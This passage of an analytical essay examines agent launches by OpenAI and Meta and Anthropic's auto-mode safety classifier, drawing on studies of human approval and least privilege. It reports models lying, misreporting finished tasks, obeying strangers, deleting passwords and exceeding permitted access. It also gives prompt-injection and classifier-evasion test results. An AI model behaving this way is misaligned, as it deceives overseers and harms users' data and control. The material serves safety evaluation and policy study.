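OpenAI unveiled its own always-on agents, called Dots, on 29 September, three weeks after Muse. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*, calls them an answer to Meta's agent, which had topped the app download charts. But OpenAI announced Dots at its annual developer conference, whose date didn't depend on Meta, so the short gap doesn't show that OpenAI was reacting to Muse. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, a source at OpenAI said that the company had held back nearly all its major launches for two weeks to announce them together, and that staff had been working long hours to get ready. The commentator Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, suspects that OpenAI had been working on Dots for some time and adjusted its presentation to compete with both Muse and Grok Bot,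 a similar agent from SpaceXAI. OpenAI's hiring of Steinberger seven months earlier fits with that guess.

Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps and, if the user agrees, to the user's laptop, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). When a dot does unprompted background research, it can only read, so it can't send messages or change anything in a connected app. It needs approval to make purchases, permanently delete data or install software, and users can add their own rules. Customers on the Enterprise plan could try Dots only if their administrator switched them on.

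OpenAI published its safety tests of Dots the same day, in an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In 100 simulated runs, each dot received 500 emails, 166 of which another AI had written to trick it into leaking information, forwarding mail or diverting payments. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and in when they asked for confirmation. OpenAI tightened the rules and reports that this dealt with the problems in the scenarios it retested, including some where the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

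OpenAI acknowledges that it was still working on known vulnerabilities when it launched Dots. It considered the release appropriate because attacks usually took a lot of preparation and needed either advanced techniques or "highly permissive prompts". Users write those prompts, so the case for release depended partly on users not giving Dots too much freedom.

Another test measured whether a dot keeps track of its permissions as it takes on more tasks. Testers gave it a first task, then a run of related tasks, then a final one, and often changed its permissions without telling it directly. With five tasks in between, it overstepped in 8.6% of trials, for example by carrying information from one task to an unrelated one. With ten, it overstepped in 19.7%. None of the breaches was severe, but the trend matters because people buy the agent to work continuously, and an office assistant can handle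 five tasks in even a quiet morning.

OpenAI cancelled a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the day before it announced Dots. The model had been due in October, and people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which relies on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Jain also said that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised actions. Buyers want an agent that doesn't give up at the first obstacle, but some obstacles are restrictions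 that somebody set deliberately.

This is evidence against the idea that labs release whatever customers will pay for. OpenAI had already slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests once it realised how good the model might be at hacking, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

But OpenAI gave up less than it might seem by dropping GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and beat Anthropic's best models on a wide range of benchmarks, so OpenAI was not falling behind. Customers still got an always-on agent on the planned day, running on the older model. OpenAI also had unusual reasons for caution that autumn, because its agents had been breaking into websites during training. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the wait was short. If a lab withheld the agent itself while a rival's agent topped the download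 charts, that would be much stronger evidence that safety can outweigh demand.

OpenAI at first limited Dots to expensive plans, then opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. It also launched them in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. OpenAI attributed the timing to two months of improving Dots with its heaviest users and to newer models that were cheaper to run (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A month earlier, the head of ChatGPT's consumer business had said that wider access would need a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI then began sending some tasks to cheaper models, including GPT-6.2 Sol, which it says costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks.

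On this account, demand existed all along, and computing costs delayed the release. OpenAI also had financial reasons to find more subscribers. Forlini cites reports that the company was struggling to raise $20 billion from investors and expected to spend $45 billion more in 2026 than it took in.

### Rivals and investors

Rivalry and demand are hard to separate, because a rival's agent threatens a lab only if customers might switch to it. But labs can also fear losing customers who aren't asking for more autonomy. Many developers ran OpenClaw on Chinese models, which were good enough and cheaper than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Vanian quotes a consultant who suspects that this was the moment big AI companies had feared. If people grow attached to an agent and treat the model inside it as replaceable, the lab that makes the model can no longer count on keeping them. That risk alone would give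 every lab a reason to sell its own agent, even if its customers were content with a chatbot.

Some of the labs' motives have little to do with customers. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, told Axios that Muse was an early step towards "personal superintelligence", the company's long-term research goal. A lab with that goal would build agents even if the first few lost money. Labs also make promises to investors on earnings calls and need to raise money from them, so investors can press for a launch before any customer has seen the product.

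A rough way to tell these motives apart is to look at what labs did when few people wanted their agents. Consumers largely ignored OpenAI's and Perplexity's browser agents in 2025, but both companies kept building agents, so the releases did not depend on strong demand. Demand may still have made them faster, larger or more ambitious, as it seems to have done after OpenClaw.

### Demand that sellers create

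Jensen Huang's remark that every company needs an OpenClaw strategy was a sales pitch as well as a forecast, because Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on. Nvidia's *Nemotron Labs* estimates that autonomous agents need 1,000 times as much computing as the reasoning models before them, which needed 100 times as much as earlier chatbots. The same post recommends agents for work where a company wants AI to act rather than only make suggestions, and it suggests two Nvidia computers to run them on. Vanian reports that Nvidia built its free security software partly to spur adoption and make large businesses comfortable with OpenClaw.

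OpenClaw already had a quarter of a million stars when Huang spoke in March, so he didn't create the original enthusiasm, but he told companies that a hobbyists' craze applied to them. This affects how much responsibility falls on buyers. A company that connected an agent to its databases because it had a backlog of invoices made its own choice. If it did so because its board had heard it would fall behind without an agent strategy, it was responding partly to people who profit when companies adopt agents, though it still chose the permissions.

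Meta and OpenAI also created demand by making their agents easy to try. Muse is free for most uses, and Meta can promote it to the billions of people who use its other apps. Three weeks after launching Muse for consumers, on the day OpenAI announced Dots, Meta connected it to tools that small businesses use. Owners who already relied on Muse at home could now use it at work, so some of the business demand for agents may begin as a consumer habit.

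### What the labs say about their reasons

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, introduced Dots as "the thing you've asked for the most", as quoted by Siegler. This is the most direct claim by a lab that customers wanted an agent and got one, but a chief executive would say the same on stage about almost any product, and Altman gave no figures. Anthropic's explanation of Cowork is more convincing because Anthropic pointed to something users were already doing.

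When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it told businesses that giving AI access to their systems "requires confidence in how it will act". It also reported that in its tests of difficult office tasks, the model caused unintended outcomes 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A lab advertises a figure like that only if it expects buyers to care. Comparisons like this could let customers reward caution, although OpenAI designed and ran the test and chose to publish the result.

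Anthropic wrote for a different audience in its prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes warnings that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The prospectus also includes the usual warnings about competition. Anthropic does not say in either kind of warning that it releases agents sooner because customers or rivals press it to. Lawyers list nearly every conceivable risk in such documents, partly so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned.

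The prospectus does describe one occasion when Anthropic refused a very large customer. The company would not let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic is still fighting in court. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases.

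## How much autonomy users grant in practice

Users decide how long a released agent may work alone and which of its actions to check. Logs of those decisions are better evidence than launch dates of how much autonomy people want. The fullest public analysis is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which covers millions of interactions with Claude.

Anthropic could follow Claude Code sessions from beginning to end. It also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API, the service that connects other companies' software to Claude, but could examine those only individually. Privacy rules kept its staff from reading the conversations, so Claude classified them and the staff checked its judgements against internal data where they could.

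### Long runs grew while the typical run stayed short

Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

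Rapid growth in the number of users probably kept the typical turn short. New users give Claude less freedom than experienced users do, so their arrival lowers the median even if experienced users let it run longer. Better models can also shorten turns by working faster or by splitting a job among several agents. And a user who wants one line of code changed doesn't need a 45-minute run, however much they trust the agent.

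The longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that growing trust, harder tasks and product improvements explain part of the increase. Later data from outside the company fit this account less well. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* draws on Claude Code records from companies that use Jellyfish to track their software teams. In spring 2026, the longest runs stayed at roughly 70 to 100 minutes with Opus 4.6. With its successor, Opus 4.7, they rose above 150 minutes before settling near 90, so people seem to have tested the new model's limits when it arrived.

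Some of those long runs involved little work. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build process, and another that checked something every ten minutes and produced nothing.

Short runs can still involve many actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each instruction set off around ten actions on average. A typical session had four instructions, so an agent that asked about every action would ask about 40 times in a session. Novices' instructions led to about five actions each and experts' to about 12. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it.

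### Approving less and interrupting more

When Anthropic collected its February data, Claude Code by default asked for approval before each action that could change something, but users could turn these prompts off. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

Part of that rise may reflect which users remain in the data at high session counts. Anthropic counted only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted fewer permission prompts from the start.

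Experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something looks wrong.

Interrupting an agent is a weak defence against sudden damage. A user can stop an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong files, but not a deletion that takes a second. Users interrupted Claude mainly to supply missing context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

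Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". It cites METR, a research group that tests AI systems, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In practice, the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, since METR measures how long a person would need, in tests where mistakes have no real consequences. A 50% success rate is also too low for most users to leave an agent alone with important work.

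Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence. From August to December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If Anthropic is right that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, labs were offering more than most users demanded, as they had with the browser agents that consumers ignored in 2025. Much of the pressure for more autonomy came from heavy users.

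### Rules that stop the questions

Many programmers had used allow-rules to skip some approval prompts while keeping others. An allow-rule is a line in a settings file that names commands Claude may run without asking. Claude Code normally asks before running most shell commands because the shell, the program that runs typed commands, lets an agent do anything its user could do by typing, such as deleting a folder or uploading a file.

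A rule that approves every Python command lets Claude do almost anything, because Claude writes the programs that Python runs, and those programs can delete files, send data or start other commands. A rule for "npm test" is much narrower, since it approves only the command that runs a project's tests. Programmers write broad rules like the Python one to avoid approving one harmless script after another, and the rules stay in force in later sessions.

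| Setting | What Claude Code does without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual mode | Reads files in the project and runs commands that only look things up |
| Manual mode with a rule for one test command | Also runs that test |
| Manual mode with a rule for Python | Also runs any Python program, including one that issues other commands |
| Bypass mode | Nearly everything |
| Auto mode | Reads files, edits those in the project, and does most other things if a second AI model clears them |

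Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users in June had written a rule allowing shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for Python or similar tools, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice. These are probably percentages of all active users, which would mean that nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. If they are percentages of the rule-writers instead, about a quarter of active users had a broad rule. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

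A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Users can start it with an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions", so most must have known the risk. The share of users who started sessions this way was probably lower, because heavy users start more sessions and turn off prompts more often. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, but that includes users who did so only once.

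These settings all change Claude's autonomy, but none limits its access. Bypass mode puts little at risk on an isolated machine that holds only a copy of one project, but a rule allowing Python on a laptop with the password to a live database puts that database at risk. Anthropic's figures don't distinguish between these cases, so they can't show how much of this autonomy was unnecessary.

Product builders also influence how broad the rules are. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that OpenCode by default runs commands inside a project without asking. A user could therefore grant an agent wide autonomy without changing any settings. If OpenCode does ask and the user picks "always allow", it approves a limited pattern, such as every command that begins "git commit", rather than the whole shell.

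### How auto mode works

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March 2026 as a preview for customers on its Team plan. The announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), described the existing default as "purposefully conservative" and offered auto mode as a safer alternative to skipping permissions. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, takes over most approvals. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also by Anthropic, describes how this works.

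1. Claude Code approves actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, along with anything that matches the user's narrower rules. It ignores broad rules, such as one for Python, while auto mode is on.
2. It approves edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and undo them later.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, which gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. In a test on 10,000 real actions, this step alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones.
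4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again at greater length. This reduced the harmless actions it blocked to 0.4%.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages Claude has read. Claude's explanations therefore can't influence its decisions, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it directly. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

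Auto mode is close to Drexler's idea of software that learns which few actions would worry people. Drexler's system would ask a person about those actions, whereas auto mode usually blocks them and continues working.

The classifier also misses some actions it should block. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it took a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared copy of the code.

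Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who skipped every check, but arguably a regression for anyone who approved each action carefully. It recommended auto mode for people who were skipping checks, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort.

### The new default

Less than five months later, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode. People who had chosen another default could keep it, though Claude Code might prompt them once to switch.

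Enterprise customers and companies that use Claude through a cloud provider got longer to review the switch to auto mode as the default. Their administrators could adopt it early or turn auto mode off. By late September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the new default, Anthropic had released a version of Claude Code that applied it to these customers too. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan from that version on. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in manual mode.

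On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organizations. Anthropic said it had tested auto mode internally and with outside attackers, but the figures it published were for Claude Code, so they may not hold for other kinds of work.

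### Whether users loosened the product

Anthropic's justification is that many users had stopped reading the prompts. Users approved 97% of the prompts but rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they were willing to say no. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because most commands are routine and an attentive reviewer would approve most of them. Users also reject plans to ask for revisions that may have nothing to do with danger. Experiments can test more directly whether people read the prompts, and in one Anthropic experiment, auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid reviewers did.

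According to Anthropic, Gusto, a technology company that serves small businesses, adopted auto mode because fatigue from repeated prompts was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May had included at least one block, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the classifier was "doing real work". But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as in the March test, a session in which it checks 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so the figure alone doesn't show that any of the blocked actions were dangerous.

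*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's site, quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, as saying that the few blocks he saw made sense. Kunsman still checks each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he says.

Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, hated approving permission prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous to allow. Before auto mode existed, Nuro engineer Kai Zhou had started building a substitute that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. Nuro wanted autonomy without the risk, as Nvidia and Perplexity assumed business customers did when they responded to OpenClaw. With auto mode, Zhou left an agent running from 10 pm to 5 am and found three proposed code changes in the morning.

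Claude Code's auto mode is stricter for users who had already turned off permission prompts, because it suspends their broad rules and adds a check, but looser for those who had been reading the prompts. Vonk chose auto mode in June, but notes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it.

Auto mode does more than replace a check that users had abandoned. According to Anthropic's documentation, it also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This makes the agent more autonomous even for users who never ignored a prompt. In February, Anthropic had called such stops an important kind of oversight, and had found that on complex tasks Claude stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

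Anthropic also benefits when its agents run longer, because customers who pay by usage pay more when an agent does more. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

On balance, the evidence of demand is stronger here than for most of the agent launches, because users changed their own settings before Anthropic changed the product.

 

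Those settings show that users dislike constant prompts. Anthropic could have addressed this by asking about fewer actions, making narrow rules easier to write, or making its sandbox easier to maintain, but it chose a remedy that also lets its agents run for hours.

### Whose choices the logs record

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company's customers, and most of them are programmers. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers can test an agent's work and usually undo it. A finance department often can't do the same when an agent pays suppliers, so it may be slower to stop requiring approvals.

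The Claude Code figures also describe users, who are often not the buyers. An engineer who writes a Python rule on a work laptop saves their own time but puts their employer's data at risk, perhaps without the employer knowing. In other cases the employer decides, as when Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic's settings data don't separate users' choices from employers'.

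The API sample is closer to what buyers do because it includes agents that thousands of customers built for themselves. About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. About 73% of calls appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. Human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

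These figures probably overstate human oversight, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. They also count actions rather than agents, so an agent that edits thousands of files outweighs one that pays ten invoices. Tool calls can't measure standing access, because they show little about the permissions an agent holds but never uses.

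## Tests of whether human approval prevents harm

A buyer who turns off approval prompts loses whatever protection the prompts gave. Researchers can't measure that protection from usage logs, which record that somebody clicked "approve" but not whether they read the request. Researchers have to plant requests that they know are dangerous and see who stops them.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic ran such an experiment before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic also tested the AI classifier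 that handles most approvals in auto mode on the same commands.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode stopped 937 (89.0%). Anthropic reports that auto mode alone stopped 800 and the tester alone stopped 6, so 137 were stopped by both and 110 by neither.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
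| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that used both the classifier and human approval would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than with the classifier alone. The testers stopped only 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to spot too.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. A typical Claude Code session involves about 40 actions, so people who approve each one would see nearly that many prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, some of the decline may come from testers who clicked quickly and so saw more prompts.

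### Reasons to doubt the 13.6%

Anthropic sells the product, designed the study and wanted to justify a new default. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. Someone protecting their own company's database would probably check commands more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the planted commands were not subtle.

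One-click approval is also a weak form of human review. In careful peer review, an engineer reads the whole proposed change, knows its purpose, and can ask questions or send it back. The experiment provides little evidence about how well such review works, or about whether an accountant would notice a forged invoice. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

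The experiment compares a person with a classifier, but a buyer who removes the person without adding a classifier has neither safeguard. In Claude Code's bypass mode, nearly all of these commands would have run.

### What review is worth at these catch rates

The earlier cost example assumed that a reviewer catches half of harmful actions, that losses without controls average $50 per action, that the buyer bears 10% of losses, and that each review costs $5. Using the measured catch rates instead changes the result considerably.

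| Reviewer | Share of harmful actions caught | Loss prevented per action, for society | Loss prevented per action, for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier assumption | 50% | $25.00 | $2.50 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | $6.80 | $0.68 |
| Tester after 50 prompts | 5% | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| Auto mode | 89% | $44.50 | $4.45 |

At $5 per review, the average tester's reviews prevent barely more loss to society than they cost, and the tired tester's prevent less than they cost. If auto mode is already running, adding a human reviewer prevents only about 28 cents of additional loss per action.

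But a careless review costs about 3 cents, not $5, because it takes three seconds of a $40-an-hour employee's time. Even a 5% catch rate saves the buyer more than that. The bigger problem is delay, as when an agent stops at 11 pm and waits until morning for an approval it will probably get. Reflexive approval is therefore worth having where someone is at the screen anyway, provided the company doesn't mistake it for a serious safeguard.

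### Real sessions and outside attacks

Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

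Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. If many people approve actions by hand when working on live infrastructure, as Gusto's Chad Kunsman does, manual sessions will include more chances to damage a live system, even if the approvals prevent some of the damage. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so a mode that set off more false alarms would look safer than it was.

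Anthropic had two outside companies attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic which ones worked. Apollo then retested the improved classifier, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so auto mode's classifier had very few attacks to stop. The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about automatic review, because attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with an automatic reviewer. Neither company tested how people would have handled the same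 attacks.

### Prompts that people can judge

People did much better in an experiment unconnected to any AI lab. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. A second group, who saw only the actions a model passed on to them, blocked 53.9%.

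This study used few prompts, and each described the action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient. The excess actions were also milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The studies are too different to show which of these factors mattered most, but they suggest that a company can improve its reviewers' catch rate by changing what it asks them and how often.

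A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The share of excess actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on each action individually. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the excess actions. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked nothing that the task needed, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. All three groups reported feeling in control. No real money or data was at stake, so people may be stricter with their own accounts.

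*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt lacked the information they needed to decide. Approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, approves whatever code the script contains.

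*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, told a US government consultation that approval fatigue was a core vulnerability. Microsoft, which also sells agents, argued that they should send people only higher-impact or uncertain actions for approval.

### Agents with more access than they need

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents with wide access. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted use of the command line, in some cases with administrator rights. The eleven resulting case studies include agents that obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information and damaged their own systems. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without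 properly checking that the secret was gone. Several agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished.

These agents weren't especially autonomous. People started most of their actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act alone. Their access still allowed them to do damage. The researchers were looking for failures and had no comparison group of agents with narrow access, so the study shows that such damage is possible but not how common it is.

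Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents use access they don't need. They gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could do the job. For a question about a calendar, for example, a model might choose between a calendar reader and a tool that could also open email and files. Six models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in under 10%.

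The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a dropped connection, and models often switched to a broad tool in response. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only five tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help, since nothing in these tasks was harmful. Telling three small models to prefer narrow tools did help, but less once those tools had returned errors. Newer models may be better at keeping to narrow tools, although agents still overstepped their permissions in OpenAI's recent tests of Dots.

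Agents can also exceed their instructions without a broad tool. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding products on 500 harmless tasks. When asked to tidy a folder that held some junk and the only copy of a live system's passwords, three of the four products deleted the passwords.

Three of the products continue without asking by default, and they overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 27.7% in Claude Code without auto mode's classifier and 1.1% in OpenHands. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, so asking didn't obviously make it less useful. However, the products differ in other ways, and the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out.

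Stating what the agent may touch also helped. In a smaller set of 76 paired tasks, it cut overstepping in Claude Code from 15.8% to 3.9% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 17.1% to zero with another model. For the second model, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points in the more varied main set. A buyer can easily add such an instruction, but it doesn't prevent the agent from disobeying.

### What narrower access costs

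Companies were granting too much access long before they had AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis, which found that cloud accounts used just 1% of their permissions. Trimming an agent's permissions is hard because its tasks change. Read-only access to one code repository might stop an attack today, but the agent's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access.

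One solution is to set new limits for each task. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) has a model write rules about which tools the agent may use and how, for example allowing it to send chat messages only to one named person. The model proposes changes to the rules as the agent learns more. A separate, non-AI program checks each change, applies it at once if it narrows access, and requires approval if it widens access. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks, this cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent remained about as useful. Only 6% of the rule changes needed approval, so a company using this method could keep access narrow with few prompts.

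*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared Progent with auto mode and three other systems on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. It tested whether each system would allow actions that the task didn't require. If the task was to raise a rent payment, for instance, the system should allow that change but refuse to redirect a different payment to a stranger. The score is the share of unneeded actions that a system would allow, with irreversible payments counting 27 times as much as harmless reads.

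| System | Unneeded access left open (0 is best, 1 is worst) | Drop in ordinary tasks completed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 0.30 | 3.4 |
| Progent | 0.10 to 0.13 | 0 to 5.2 |
| Permission Assistant | 0.08 to 0.13 | 11.3 to 15.5 |
| CaMeL | 0.09 to 0.10 | 4.1 to 21.6 |
| AC4A | 0.09 to 0.11 | 35.1 to 46.4 |

Auto mode left two to three times as much unneeded access open as Progent, and only slightly less than a plain list of permitted tools would (0.36). It rarely blocked an action that was allowed for the task. Anthropic built it to block destructive or unauthorised actions, not to enforce least privilege, and Sharma and colleagues tested it on office errands, not on code. They could score it only on the actions that its agent attempted. Even so, a classifier that catches most dangerous commands can leave an agent able to do much that its task doesn't need.

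Progent's small disruption to agents' work may be hard to match in a real company. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested permission limits using invented tasks at a fictional company. Limiting agents by job role removed 27.9% of unnecessary exposure, weighted by how dangerous each permission was, and adding limits for each task raised that to 84.4%. But 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed, more than twice the maximum Noyan had set in advance for practical use. The study measured what agents could have done, not harm they caused.

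Narrow limits can also block legitimate work without preventing any more harm. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a strict list of permitted actions on simulated banking tasks. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80% because the list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The attacks had already failed against both models without the list. The test covered only 20 cases, but any company that takes on new suppliers would have the same problem.

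In the earlier cost example, narrowing access was a bargain for the buyer at $2 per action but not worth it at $10. If a fifth of tasks stop for lack of a permission, and an employee can fix each stoppage for $10, the average cost is $2. If each stoppage costs $50 in staff time and delay, the average is $10. So whether a buyer narrows access may depend on how quickly someone can grant a missing permission.

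### Fewer clicks or wider access

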